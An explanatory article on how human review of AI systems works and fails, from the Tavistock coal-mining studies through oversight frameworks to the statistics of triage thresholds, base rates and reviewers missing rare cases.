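# Pairing people with software in AI governance: how human review works, fails and can be designed

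## The sociotechnical idea and the parts of an AI governance programme

AI governance within an organisation is the work of deciding which uses of artificial intelligence to allow and monitoring those already running. Software sorts cases, scores them for risk and flags those that look wrong, while people review some of the cases, make decisions and are accountable for those decisions. The people's part of this work is usually called human oversight, which means deliberate monitoring of an AI system, by people who can intervene, to reduce the risk of harm. How much harm it prevents depends on the tool, the people and how the organisation combines them. Research on how to combine people and technology began in British coal mines, before modern AI existed.

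### The coal studies

In 1949 the Tavistock Institute, a London body that applied psychology and social science to working life, started a field project in the newly nationalised coal industry. Coal was the country's chief source of power, but output was not keeping pace with mechanisation. Many miners were leaving for the factories, and absence among those who stayed averaged 20 per cent, as Eric Trist recalled in *The evolution of socio-technical systems* (1981). Trist, a founding member of the Institute, studied the mines with Ken Bamforth, a former miner training at the Institute as a researcher. They published their account of mechanised mining in 1951.

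Before mechanisation, small groups of miners took responsibility for the whole job and managed themselves. The longwall method put many more men on one long coal face and gave each of them a single task. One shift cut under the coal, the next shovelled it on to a conveyor, and a third moved the conveyor forward for the following day. Poor work by one shift caused problems for the next, but supervisors now had to coordinate the work instead of the men themselves. According to Grote (2002), the older groups were paid for the total coal that all three shifts produced, whereas the specialised groups were paid for their own task. Grote names the lack of direct coordination between tasks as the main cause of the lost productivity.

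Bamforth had also reported an exception. In the Haighmoor seam, at the Yorkshire colliery where he used to work, miners using newer methods had returned to largely self-governing groups that swapped roles and shifts. Absence was low, accidents were rare and output was high. Trist concluded that machinery does not dictate a single form of organisation. The regional coal board, fearing a loss of managerial control, stopped the research and did not want the 1951 paper to mention Haighmoor.

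In a later and closer test, described in *Alternative Work Organizations*, Trist, Higgin and colleagues compared two coal faces in the Durham coalfield. Both were in the same seam and had the same cutting technology and set of jobs. On the "conventional" face, 38 men worked in 14 groups, each with its own task and pay sheet. On the "composite" face, 41 men formed one team, rotated between tasks and shifts, and split a single pay sheet equally.

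| Measure | Conventional face | Composite face |
|---|---|---|
| Shifts lost to absence | 20.0% | 8.2% |
| Working time spent outside the production cycle | 32% | under 1% |
| Production cycles running late | 69% | 5% |
| Output as a share of estimated potential | 78% | 95% |

Most of that 32 per cent was work that one group made for another. Cutters, who earned by the yard, left coal behind for the fillers to dig out. The fillers left an average of 11 per cent of the coal on the face, and the men who moved the conveyor had to clear it before they could start. Nobody objected, because the extra work brought extra pay.

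These figures come from a single pair of faces, and the researchers claim to have established only the direction of the effect, not its size. Raw output per man was about 50 per cent higher on the composite face, but the advantage falls to a little over 20 per cent after allowing for thicker coal and better haulage. (Trist later put it at 25 per cent.) The composite team had also chosen its own members and worked under a different pay scheme, either of which could explain part of the gap. Trist, Higgin and colleagues removed some of this doubt by comparing two composite faces with the same pay agreement and equally experienced, self-selected teams. The team that rotated more freely extracted 2 to 3 per cent more of the available coal, month after month, and had slightly lower absence. This effect is much smaller, but the two teams also differed much less in how they were organised.

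### From best match to joint optimisation

Trist and his colleagues first described their aim as a "best match" between the social and the technical side of work. Fred Emery, an Australian who had joined them, restated it in the 1960s as joint optimisation, which means designing the social and technical parts together instead of fitting people around a finished tool. He reasoned that the technical side follows physical laws and the social side follows human purposes, yet neither produces anything without the other. A designer who perfects only one therefore leaves the whole working less well than it could. The cutters' pay is a small example, because it got the most yards out of the cutters but the least out of everyone who came after them.

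Albert Cherns, an associate of the Institute, turned the idea into nine design principles in 1976. Mumford, in *Socio-technical Design*, gives them in short form. The following bear most directly on review work:

- Minimal critical specification: managers fix the goal and the few rules that are essential, and leave the method to the people doing the work.
- Control at the source: the group in which a problem arises deals with it, as close as possible to where it started.
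- Information flow: information goes first to the people who need it in order to act, and only then to their managers.
- Support congruence: pay, targets and management's own conduct reward the behaviour that the design calls for.
- Incompletion: design never stops, because conditions keep changing.

A firm that asks its reviewers to be careful and then ranks them by cases closed per hour violates support congruence. If it reports a tool's errors to the vendor but not to the people who rely on the tool every day, its information flow is wrong. Control at the source is harder to apply, because governance usually calls for some distance between those who build a system and those who check it. US guidance, for example, recommends that federal agencies have different employees test a system from those who develop or deploy it, according to an essay on AI risk management from the Knight First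 Amendment Institute, a research centre at Columbia University. The composite mining team could safely police itself because its members had to deal with the results of their own bad work on the next shift, whereas a product team often does not.

The principles were also hard to keep in place. Many companies tried them in the 1970s, but by Mumford's account few of these efforts had any long-term success, because bureaucracy looked stronger and safer. In one mining area with self-governing teams, new pay deals split the teams up, and the old system was back within a year or two.

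Xu and Gao (2024) adapt the principles to AI in *An intelligent sociotechnical systems (iSTS) framework*. They place people's skills, attitudes, roles, culture and rewards in the social part of a system, and infrastructure, tools and processes in the technical part. They point out that earlier designers could take the technology as fixed. AI systems can change with new data and produce outputs that are hard to predict. This makes incompletion a practical concern, since an update to the tool can upset an arrangement that worked the week before.

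Herrmann's *Comparing Socio-technical Design Principles with Guidelines for Human-Centered AI* revises eight older rules of thumb using 18 papers on human-centred AI. Under the revised rules, people should be able to interrupt or correct part of an AI process without shutting all of it down, and colleagues as well as software features should help explain a system's behaviour. Herrmann also thinks that good organisational practice can compensate for AI's shortcomings. That may be right, but both papers derive their principles from reviews of earlier literature, which cannot show that offices following those principles do better.

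### What counts as a sociotechnical system

A sociotechnical system consists of people, tools, tasks and rules that produce a result together, so nobody can judge or design one part without considering the others. Emery wanted to reserve the term for organisations that depend directly on their material means for their output, such as mines and mills. An office that could not get through its caseload without software meets even this narrower definition.

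An invented example shows what the definition adds. Two housing offices use the same AI system to draft replies to tenants and the same tool to flag drafts that may contain harmful advice. Each office produces 2,000 drafts a day, and the tool flags 120 of them. In the first office, three people review the flagged drafts over an eight-hour day, which allows 12 minutes per draft. Any of them can hold a letter for as long as it takes to check. The second office has one reviewer, who has 4 minutes per draft and cannot hold a letter but can write to a manager. If the manager has not answered by five o'clock, the letter goes out.

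A laboratory test of the flagging tool would give the same score for both offices, but tenants of the second office will probably receive more bad advice. A better tool might not help them. Suppose the vendor supplies a version that catches two more harmful drafts a day but also raises 38 more needless flags. The lone reader now has 3 minutes per draft instead of 4. If the reader therefore misses three harmful drafts that they would have caught with the extra minute, and that the manager would then have stopped, the improved tool has left the tenants worse off. Adding staff would not be enough either while only the manager can stop a letter. Improving the second office requires looking at the tool, the staffing, the authority and the deadline together.

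The two housing offices differ in what the person in the process has the time and authority to do. People often use the word "sociotechnical" in weaker senses that miss this difference. Some mean only that AI has social effects. *A Sociotechnical Approach to AI Policy*, by Chen and Metcalf, distinguishes its own use of the word from this truism, which treats technology and society as separate things that occasionally affect each other. AI has social effects in both offices, so the truism cannot explain why one of them does more damage. Others mean that a person is present at some point in the process (a "human in the loop"), which is also true of both offices.

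The Durham coal faces are the nearest real parallel to the invented case, because they used the same technology with two ways of organising the work. The parallel is imperfect because pay, team membership and working method all differed at once. Real offices also rarely differ in only one respect, which is why much of the evidence on reviewers comes from experiments.

### The stages of a programme

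An AI governance programme is the set of standing roles, rules, tools and reviews through which an organisation decides which uses of AI to allow and monitors those in operation. Vendors sell software for parts of it, but Joshua Kroll of the Naval Postgraduate School argues in The Regulatory Review's *Responsible AI is a Management Problem, Not a Purchase* that a whole programme must be "built, not bought". A smoke detector protects a building only if there is also an evacuation plan and a fire service. Similarly, a tool that flags bad outputs needs staff, training, maintenance and someone with the power to respond, and the organisation has to pay for these for as long as the AI system runs.

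Kroll's second argument concerns what a buyer can test. An engineer can prove that a program has a security hole by breaking in, but no test can prove that it has none. Safety and legal compliance are similar, so a buyer who turns them into a checklist of separate requirements gets what Kroll calls an "illusion of control". Sometimes the fault lies outside the software. If a system ranks women's job applications lower because the firm has promoted few women, adjusting the ranking would not fix the problem with promotion. Kroll does not object to buying AI or to requirements as such. The comparison with fires and engines is weak in one respect, however. People notice when an engine fails, but a tenant who acts on a wrong letter may never find out that it was wrong, and the office may never hear of it, so an AI governance programme has to look for its failures.

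Programmes differ in detail, but most of the work follows a common sequence, which the housing office's letter-drafting system can illustrate. First, the organisation compiles an inventory of every AI system it uses or plans to use, with a named owner for each. Systems that staff adopt without telling anyone miss all the later stages. Next, the owner fills in a risk questionnaire about what the system does, whose data it handles, who suffers if it is wrong, and whether anyone can undo the damage. Staff or software then use the answers to assign the proposal to a risk tier. A tool that suggests meeting times might fall into the lowest tier and proceed without further review, while one that advises tenants on their rights should fall into a higher tier.

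The tier determines how thorough the review is. For a high tier, people with legal, technical and housing knowledge might examine the proposal and ask for tests. Someone with authority then approves it, refuses it, refers it to a more senior body, or approves it on conditions, for example that a person reads every flagged letter. Once the system is running, staff and software monitor its outputs, the complaints about it and any drift in its performance. When something goes wrong, staff handle the incident by limiting or stopping the system, putting things right for the people affected, tracing the cause, and correcting the questionnaire or the tiers if these failed to catch the problem.

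The tools that public AI rules call for overlap with this sequence. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay finds some combination of impact assessments, registration, audits and monitoring after release in every framework it examines. Drawing on work by the legal scholar Kenneth Bamberger, it also warns that a firm's routines can filter out the information about risk that a regulator wants. This weakness matters most at the questionnaire stage, where an owner who hopes for a quick launch has reasons to describe the system as harmless. A proposal placed in the lowest tier because of that description may never get a sceptical review.

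### Two kinds of review

The sequence contains two different jobs that are both called review. In proposal review, people decide whether the organisation should use an AI system for a particular purpose. In output review, people examine what a system already in use produces, such as a drafted letter, a fraud alert or a suggested diagnosis. A proposal reviewer may see a few dozen varied cases a year and can spend days on one, while an output reviewer may see a hundred similar cases in a day.

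Most behavioural research concerns output review, which suits experiments because a researcher can show participants many cases with known right answers, vary the tool's advice, and count the errors. Proposal review deals with questions that have no known right answer, such as whether a housing office should let software advise tenants. Findings about output review therefore apply to proposal review only as far as the two tasks are similar. They are most similar when software has already scored a proposal and the reviewer sees "low risk" at the top of the file.

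### The basic vocabulary

A reviewer is a person who examines a case, an AI output or a proposed AI use and can approve, change, stop or escalate it. Reviewers may work at several levels of an organisation, from the front desk to the board. The lone reader in the second housing office counts as a reviewer, though a weak one, because that person can escalate cases. Automated triage is software that sorts cases by estimated risk and so determines which ones reviewers see, in what order and with what label. The flagging tool triages letters, and a scoring rule that assigns risk tiers triages proposals.

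The base rate is the share of all cases that are in fact harmful or wrong. If 40 of the 2,000 daily drafts contain harmful advice, the base rate is 2 per cent. If 36 of the 120 flagged drafts are among those 40, the tool has made 4 misses (harmful drafts it passed as safe) and 84 false alarms (safe drafts it flagged as harmful). Seven out of ten flags are false alarms, even though the tool has caught nine-tenths of the harmful drafts and wrongly flagged only about 4 per cent of the safe ones. Such proportions are common when harmful cases are rare. Reviewers can add misses and false alarms of their own.

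An override is a reviewer's decision that departs from the tool's recommendation, such as sending a letter the tool flagged or holding back one it passed. The term is neutral, since an override can be right or wrong. A reviewer is right to send any of the 84 safe letters that the tool flagged, but sending any of the 36 harmful ones undoes the tool's correct decision to flag it.

### Value and harm

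The value of oversight is the harm it prevents, less the harm and cost it causes. "Harm" should be read strictly in both places. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay distinguishes harm, a negative impact that has occurred, from hazard, a possible future one, and warns that reducing hazards part by part may not reduce harm. After Hurricane Katrina, the authorities spent 14.5 billion dollars on a flood control system around the levee that had broken, although weakened public services and other failing infrastructure had also contributed to the deaths. In the housing office, a more sensitive flagging tool reduces a hazard, but it reduces harm only if fewer tenants act on bad advice as a result.

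The downsides of review are delay, cost, wrong overrides and false assurance. Suppose reviewers stop 30 of the 36 harmful letters that the tool flagged, but also block 10 sound ones and delay all 120 by a day. Whether the review is worth the reviewers' salaries depends on how much worse a wrong letter is than a late one. For a tenant facing eviction the next morning, a late letter may be just as bad as a wrong one. The value of a review programme is also difficult to measure, because its results have to be compared with what would have happened without it.

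False assurance is the unfounded belief that review is keeping a system safe. It causes harm when people who rely on the review take more risks. A manager who trusts the reviewers may buy a weaker drafting system, drop a second check, or extend the system from routine repairs to eviction notices. If the reviewers catch very little, these decisions leave tenants worse off than they would have been with no review and a more cautious manager.

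## The division of review work between people and software

How much harm reviewers prevent depends partly on which tasks an organisation gives them and which it leaves to software. Psychologists and engineers argued about how to divide such work decades before software could score job applicants or draft letters.

### Allocating tasks

In 1951 the American psychologist Paul Fitts and his colleagues, writing about air traffic control, listed what people and machines each do better. According to their list, people are better at noticing faint signals, recognising patterns, improvising and exercising judgement, while machines are faster and stronger, repeat routine operations reliably, calculate better and can do many things at once. A designer can use such a list to assign each task in a job to whichever does it better.

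The lists go out of date, since software now recognises many patterns that Fitts would have left to people. A deeper problem is that separating tasks changes them. An official who reads a whole application to score it notices details that also help reveal a wrong score. If software does the scoring, the official has to check the result without having done that reading.

In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, who studied the remote control of undersea vehicles, described the division as a ten-level scale, from a person doing everything to the computer acting without consulting anyone. At one level near the middle, the computer acts only if a person approves, and at the next it acts unless a person vetoes the action in time. This small difference has a large effect when the reviewer is off sick, because every action waits under an approval rule but goes ahead under a veto rule. The weaker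 of the two housing offices used a veto rule, so doubtful letters went out at five o'clock unless the manager stopped them.

Guidance for practitioners tends to use a shorter scale. AI Forum New Zealand's *Define Human Oversight Points* describes three roles. A person "in the loop" approves each decision, a person "on the loop" watches the system run and can step in, and people "in command" shape how the organisation uses the system over time. The forum advises organisations to choose an arrangement for each system separately, even when systems are technically similar, because the same software can do more damage in one setting than another.

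Many designers have automated whatever they could and left the rest to people, without following any list or scale. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge criticised this habit in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). The leftover tasks may have nothing in common except that nobody knew how to automate them. They usually include handling rare and difficult cases and watching the automation. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that people are bad at long periods of passive watching. This method therefore gives people a task they do poorly, then expects them to take over when the work is hardest.

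Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, report the related criticism that organisations often buy an AI system because they expect it to outperform their staff, then rely on the same staff to catch its mistakes. They advise designing oversight as a job with some variety, autonomy and feedback, and a manageable workload, which amounts to applying joint optimisation to reviewers.

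### What software does in practice

Software in a review process may sort cases, recommend a decision, draft a text, monitor a running system or make the decision itself. Each of these leaves the reviewer with different work. Fabric, a public repository of deployed AI uses, contains real examples. Jorgensen, Brogle and colleagues (2025) built it by interviewing practitioners about 20 systems in operation and drawing a flowchart of each system with them, as they describe in *Documenting Deployment with Fabric*.

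One hospital tool in the repository sorts CT scans so that radiologists see the high-risk ones first. The radiologists still make the diagnosis, but the tool affects how long each patient waits. A lending tool recommends whether to grant credit, and credit officers make the decision. The number of officers who must review a loan depends partly on its size. A note-taking tool drafts a record of a consultation, and whoever checks the draft has to notice what is missing as well as what is wrong. An insurance tool denies a claim without human involvement if the claim is simple and the tool's confidence is high enough, and the customer can only appeal afterwards. Monitoring software, unlike these tools, tracks an AI system's performance over time and can, for instance, warn a technician when error rates rise.

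The boundaries between these functions depend on what people do with the software's output. If software sorts cases for review and nobody ever reviews the ones it puts last, it is in effect deciding those cases.

Jorgensen and colleagues grouped the 20 uses by whether a person can affect the final output.

| Who determines the final output | Number of uses | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The software alone | 4 | Report on an older person's physical risks |
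| The software, unless a check sends the case to a person | 4 | Insurance claims |
| A person, who must approve the software's output | 5 | Credit applications |
| A person, who may use the output in a larger piece of work | 7 | Chest X-rays |

All four uses in the top row were subject to regulation, the strictest form of institutional control in the study. An organisation can evidently have regulation or a human check on the output without having both.

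The report on physical risks also shows how human review can happen at the wrong point. Someone over 65 does exercises with a physiotherapist while a camera records them. One AI model turns the video into a moving skeleton, which the physiotherapist checks and can reject if the quality is poor. Another model then produces the risk report, which goes to the user unchecked. A manager could truthfully say that a physiotherapist reviews the AI's output, and most listeners would assume this meant the risk report.

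Fabric uses a small sample that the researchers recruited largely through their own contacts. They could not verify what practitioners told them, and they did not measure whether any of the oversight worked. Most practitioners could name regulations or industry standards that they followed, but not best-practice guidance on AI governance. A few realised only partway through the interview that their system contained several models, so they could not have placed checks on the ones they had not known about.

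### The task layer and the oversight layer

The framework that Gaube and colleagues developed from a 2025 research seminar in Germany separates the work that an AI system supports from the work of overseeing the system. The task layer consists of the task, the AI system, the people who use it and the organisational rules around them. The oversight layer likewise consists of an oversight task, the people assigned to it, any software that helps them and its own rules. One person can have a role in both layers. Treating oversight as separate work makes it harder for an organisation to assume that whoever uses a tool will also find the time to oversee it.

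Within the oversight layer, Gaube and colleagues distinguish at least three kinds of oversight. Real-time oversight deals with single outputs before they cause harm. Systemic oversight looks for patterns across many cases and can lead to retraining or redesign. Compliance oversight enforces the organisation's legal and contractual duties. The people responsible for each kind follow the same loop. They monitor information from the task layer, assess the risk, decide whether to act, intervene if necessary, and then monitor the effects. If they cannot deal with a problem, they pass it to someone in another part of the oversight layer.

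The framework comes with a template on which an organisation describes both layers and each step of the loop. The researchers filled it in for four uses of AI, including a hiring tool. Applicants record video answers to interview questions. The tool transcribes the answers and uses a model trained on 1,000 earlier applicants to score each applicant's fit for the job from 0 to 100 per cent. A hiring manager then decides whom to invite and may ignore the score. Poor sound leads to transcription errors, which are worse for applicants whose first language is not English and can lower their scores.

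| Kind of oversight | Who does it | What they monitor | What they can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Hiring manager | Sound quality, transcription errors and accents in each recording | Ignore the score and assess the applicant independently |
| Systemic | Technician | Performance and fairness measures across groups of applicants | Warn the others or stop the scoring |
| Compliance | Compliance officer | Whether reported problems are fairness issues | Warn the others, stop the scoring or propose a remedy |

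Suppose an applicant with a strong accent and a cheap microphone receives a score of 35. The manager sees a warning that the transcript probably contains many errors. Judging that the score may be far too low, the manager disregards it, watches the recording, assesses the applicant without the tool and reports the problem. The technician checks whether similar applicants have been scoring lower for some time, and the compliance officer considers whether the pattern is discriminatory.

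This sequence can break down even if everyone is competent. When Gaube and colleagues filled in the template, they noticed that two designated overseers might each leave the work to the other. The manager might assume that the technician's dashboard will reveal any serious fault, while the technician takes a lack of complaints from managers as a sign that individual cases are fine. The power to stop the scoring creates a similar problem, because both the technician and the compliance officer have it and their instructions leave its use to their discretion. Requiring the technician to stop the scoring once errors pass a fixed threshold would remove the ambiguity.

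Nobody observed this failure in a working office. The exercise is evidence that filling in the form can help people find gaps in a plan, but it cannot show that organisations using the form prevent more harm.

Gaube and colleagues also describe three increasingly demanding ways for oversight to be effective. With handover, a person takes over when the tool fails or reaches its limits, as when it cannot transcribe a recording. Error detection requires the person to notice a score that looks plausible but is wrong. Synergy requires them to correct the wrong scores and leave the right ones alone, ideally until person and tool together do better than either would alone. Experiments have tested directly whether such combinations do better. An organisation that has arranged only for handover should not expect its managers to catch plausible errors, since nothing in that arrangement prompts them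 to look.

### Four conditions for effective oversight

A person assigned to oversee a system is not necessarily able to do so. Sterz and colleagues argue that a person oversees a system effectively if and only if they have causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. Each condition can fail while the others hold, as four imaginary hiring managers illustrate.

The first manager hears that a transcript is wrong and wants to correct the score, but the system sends out rejections automatically, and she can only leave a comment in a file that nobody reads. She lacks causal power, the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. Sterz and colleagues call choices like her comment "pseudo-options" and compare them to a stop button that does not work. Having only pseudo-options may also change how overseers see their role. In the drone-crash experiment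 in *Don't blame me* (2026), participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and less causally connected to the crash than those who had one. This result concerns what participants felt, not how well they oversaw the drone.

Another manager can overturn any score but sees only the number. He cannot tell whether a score of 35 reflects a weak applicant or a poor microphone. He lacks epistemic access, which means sufficient knowledge of the situation, the risk and the action that would reduce it. Access to the recording and a warning about sound quality might be enough, even if he does not understand everything about the model.

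A colleague of theirs has the authority, the recordings and the training, and she wants to be fair. But this is her ninetieth recording of the day, almost all the scores so far have been reasonable, and she can no longer concentrate. Sterz and colleagues would say she lacks self-control, the ability to choose an action and carry it through. They give the similar example of someone monitoring a fleet of self-driving vehicles where almost nothing ever happens. They accept that a person who loses self-control may also lose knowledge or power, so cases where only self-control is missing are probably rare.

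The last manager is alert, knows that a score is unfairly low and could correct it, but he leaves it alone because his bonus depends on filling posts quickly. His intentions do not fit the role, because reviewers must be willing to reduce risks and give proper weight to other people's interests. A prejudiced reviewer who deliberately marks down good applicants would fail the same condition more seriously. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) suggests that more satisfying work could make reviewers more likely to have suitable intentions, but acknowledges that designers may not be able to prevent poor oversight by people with conflicting interests.

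Sterz and colleagues warn about such conflicts in hiring. A manager whose job is to invite only the best candidates may resist correcting unfairness if the only remedy is to invite people who appear less suitable. Gaube and colleagues give a hiring example with much the same conflict, in which the real-time overseer is the hiring manager, who is also responsible for completing the hiring quickly. Giving the oversight to someone without a hiring target might solve this, but a more detailed form would not.

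According to Sterz and colleagues, the first three conditions also make a person morally responsible for an outcome. If an organisation gives a reviewer the duty to prevent harm but withholds the power or the information, it cannot fairly blame the reviewer when harm occurs. Legal responsibility is a separate matter. Holding reviewers to account can backfire. If they must file a report whenever they override the tool but not when they agree with it, some will let a doubtful output pass because they cannot easily explain their objection.

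The four conditions come from philosophical and psychological argument, and how much power or knowledge is "sufficient" in a given setting is deliberately left open. This makes the theory hard to refute, because if a well-informed reviewer misses an error, one can always conclude that the information was not sufficient. The conditions are therefore more useful for working out why a review is failing than for predicting that a new one will succeed.

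### Software inside governance offices

Fabric and the hiring example concern the outputs of AI systems already in use. There is much less direct evidence about how governance offices divide the work of reviewing proposals. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 empirical studies involving people who work on AI in companies. In the earlier studies, individual advocates often improvised checks for fairness or transparency. Studies from 2023 onwards describe more dedicated roles, established testing procedures and internal audits. However, it often remains unclear who owns the documentation, and documents connect poorly with other governance tools. Interviews were the most common method, and only two papers reported controlled experiments, so the review mainly shows how practitioners describe their own work.

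Plenty of software exists for these offices. *PASTA* (2026), a paper on automated compliance checks, divides it into tools that predict risks, tools that verify how a system behaves, tools that interpret policies, and commercial platforms with features such as a register of AI uses and a risk assessment module. Some risk-prediction tools use a language model to suggest, from a description of a planned system, who might be affected and how. This could help a housing office that had not thought about tenants who read English poorly. But the suggestions focus narrowly on harms from particular uses and typically miss matters such as data governance and legal requirements. Buying a tool also doesn't settle who should operate it. *The "Who", "What", and "How" of Responsible AI Governance* (2025), a review of more than 220 governance tools, starts from the premise that it is still unclear who in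 an organisation should do which task, and when.

Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, is a rare reported case of software taking over proposal review. For years its staff had assessed new features for risks such as privacy violations, harm to minors and the spread of misleading content. The American broadcaster NPR, drawing on internal documents, reported in *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy and societal risks* (2025) that Meta would soon automate up to 90 per cent of these assessments. TipRanks' *Meta plans to automate many of product risk assessments, NPR reports* explains that a product team fills in a questionnaire and receives an "instant decision" listing the risks and the requirements to meet before launch. The plan made an exception for the European Union, where legal requirements are stricter, according to heise online's *Internal documents*.

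Meta disputed the report, saying that it was automating only low-risk decisions and still used human expertise for "novel and complex issues". Rob Sherman, one of its privacy executives, complained of "unfortunate mischaracterizations" and said the changes were not about replacing human reviews, according to IAPP's *Meta's risk assessment updates look toward holistic approach*.

Both versions describe plans from 2025, not results, and in both, much depends on how Meta identifies low-risk proposals. If Meta relies only on the product team's own answers, the process has the same weakness as the housing office's risk questionnaire, which an owner eager to launch can fill in too favourably. Reviewers could find out how often this happens by checking a random sample of the proposals the software cleared, provided they looked beyond the team's answers.

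### Keeping the organisation in the loop

Several of the failures described so far began with managers, who set the hiring target, decided how many recordings one person must watch, and left two people with the same power to stop the scoring. Herrmann (2025), in *Keeping the organization in the loop*, argues that putting a human in the loop achieves little unless managers also do their part. He bases the idea on research into predictive maintenance, which uses data from machines to forecast when they will need repair. The concept is untested, and he acknowledges that researchers do not yet know what motivates employees to exercise oversight.

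Managers must first tell employees explicitly that they may reject or change the software's output. Employees also need enough time and training to do this well. They need encouragement and feedback too, because a reviewer who never learns whether an override was right has little reason to make the effort again. In the hiring example, this would mean giving hiring managers time to watch recordings and telling them how the applicants they advanced despite a low score performed at interview.

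Letting people intervene without coordinating with each other creates new problems. Herrmann notes that one person's intervention can affect colleagues who do not know whether it is still in force. If the technician stops the scoring, hiring managers in other departments need to know that the scores are missing on purpose and when scoring will resume. Managers therefore have to specify who may intervene, under what conditions, and whom that person must inform.

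Someone also has to review the interventions. Herrmann wants organisations to examine whether overrides were reasonable and whether the people with the power to veto have the necessary skills. If reviewers keep making the same correction, managers should have the technical team change the tool. Otherwise, one hiring manager might have to disregard the score of every applicant with a poor microphone, and the next manager may not notice the need to do so.

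## Automated triage and what it does to a reviewer's queue

Triage software can select which cases reach a person, set the order in which they arrive, and attach a label that may influence the person's judgement. Some tools do only one of these. The flagging tool in the two housing offices selects cases, because nobody reads the drafts it passes. The hospital tool that sorts CT scans changes their order, but a radiologist still reads every scan. A hiring score is a label that may influence even a manager who watches every recording.

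If a tool selects which cases reviewers see, its misses are final, because no reviewer can stop a harmful case that never arrives. If it orders the queue, some cases wait longer, which matters little for a letter about a dripping tap but a great deal for one about an eviction. Labels can mislead reviewers about the cases they do examine, although some designers use them to make reviewers search harder where harm is likely.

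### Setting the threshold

Most triage tools give each case a score and flag those above a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more harmful cases but raises more false alarms. Signal detection theory separates the choice of threshold from the tool's ability to tell harmful cases from safe ones. Reducing both misses and false alarms requires improving that ability.

The simplest version of the theory assumes that the scores of safe cases form a bell curve, and that those of harmful cases form another of the same width further up the scale. The distance between the two peaks, in standard deviations, is d′ ("d-prime"):

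d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The hit rate is the share of harmful cases that the tool flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of safe cases that it flags. The function z converts each rate into a position on a standard bell curve, and d′ is the hit rate's position minus the false-alarm rate's. A tool that flags 90 per cent of harmful cases and 10 per cent of safe ones has a d′ of 1.28 − (−1.28), or about 2.56.

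Suppose this tool sorts 10,000 cases, of which 2 per cent are harmful. It flags 180 of the 200 harmful cases and 980 of the 9,800 safe ones, for a total of 1,160. Only 15.5 per cent of the flagged cases are harmful, and the reviewer never sees the other 20 harmful cases. A reviewer who catches 80 per cent of the harmful cases among those flagged stops 144 of the 200. Reviewing all the flagged cases at 20 minutes each takes about 387 hours.

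Without the tool, the reviewer would have to spread the same hours over all 10,000 cases, at 2.3 minutes each. The reviewer would have to catch 72 per cent of the harmful cases at that speed to stop 144. This is unlikely if each case is a letter that the reviewer must compare with a tenant's file. But a radiologist takes only 30 to 60 seconds to read a screening mammogram, according to *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI*, a Norwegian study, so the extra time per case that triage allows is less useful there.

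In the next table, the threshold changes while the tool's d′ stays at 2.56. We assume the reviewer still spends 20 minutes on each flagged case and catches 80 per cent of the harmful ones.

| Threshold | Harmful cases flagged | Safe cases flagged | Share of flags that are harmful | Harmful cases stopped | Review hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 139 | 196 | 41% | 111 | 112 |
| Middle | 180 | 980 | 15.5% | 144 | 387 |
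| Low | 190 | 1,757 | 10% | 152 | 649 |

With the high threshold, the reviewer stops about one harmful case an hour. Moving to the middle threshold stops 33 more, each requiring about 8 extra hours of review. Moving to the low one stops another 8, each requiring about 33 extra hours. Deciding whether stopping one more harmful case is worth 33 hours requires a judgement about the harm as well as statistics. It may be worth it if the harm is a wrongful eviction, but not if it is a misspelt name.

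The low threshold can also backfire if the organisation does not add staff. The original 387 hours allow only 12 minutes for each of the 1,947 flagged cases. If the reviewer's catch rate then falls below 76 per cent, the low threshold stops fewer harmful cases than the middle one did.

Breast screening illustrates the trade-off between reducing reviewers' workload and missing cases. European programmes normally have two radiologists read each mammogram. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* modelled two ways of using AI to send some mammograms to only one reader. One would have cut the workload by 44 per cent but missed one cancer that double reading found. The other would have cut it by 37 per cent and missed no cancers that double reading found. A difference of one cancer could easily be chance, so these figures are a weak basis for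 choosing between the two.

### The base rate

The base rate affects the queue as strongly as the threshold does, but the organisation cannot choose it. Here the same tool, set to the middle threshold, sorts 10,000 cases at three base rates.

| Base rate | Cases flagged | Share of flags that are harmful | Harmful cases passed unseen | Review hours per harmful case stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 1,016 | 1.8% | 2 | 23.5 |
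| 2% | 1,160 | 15.5% | 20 | 2.7 |
| 10% | 1,800 | 50% | 100 | 0.8 |

If a vendor tests this tool on a sample in which half the cases are harmful, 90 per cent of its flags will be correct. The vendor can truthfully advertise that figure to an office where fewer than 2 per cent of flags will be correct because harmful cases are much rarer. Buyers therefore need the tool's hit rate and false-alarm rate, which they can combine with their own base rate to estimate the share of flags that will be correct.

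*Mobile AI-Assisted Oral Lesion Triage for Community Oral Cancer Screening* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern from eastern Taiwan. Trained non-specialists photographed the mouths of 602 people, and a tool marked suspicious lesions red for referral to a specialist. Specialists judged 12 of the 68 lesions marked red to be high-risk, and found 4 other high-risk lesions that the tool had not marked red. More than four-fifths of the red marks were therefore false alarms, even though the tool wrongly marked fewer than 2 per cent of the lesions that were not high-risk.

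There were only 16 high-risk lesions, so the tool's true hit rate could be anywhere from about 50 to 90 per cent. The specialists could also see the tool's labels when they judged the lesions. If a green label led them to judge a high-risk lesion harmless, the tool missed more than four.

### Searching for something rare

These calculations assume that the reviewer's catch rate stays the same however rare the harmful cases are, but research on visual search suggests that it falls when they are rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people missed 7 per cent of targets when half of the displays contained one, and 30 per cent when only 1 per cent did. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. Even trained radiologists and airport screeners show it, and *Reducing the low-prevalence effect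 with probe trials* describes it as stubborn.

Psychologists disagree about why people miss rare targets. An early explanation was that people raise their threshold for reporting a target when targets are rare, which should produce more misses but fewer false alarms. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* proposes instead that searchers disengage more often when there is seldom anything to find. If so, reviewers need help staying attentive, and telling them to be more suspicious may achieve little.

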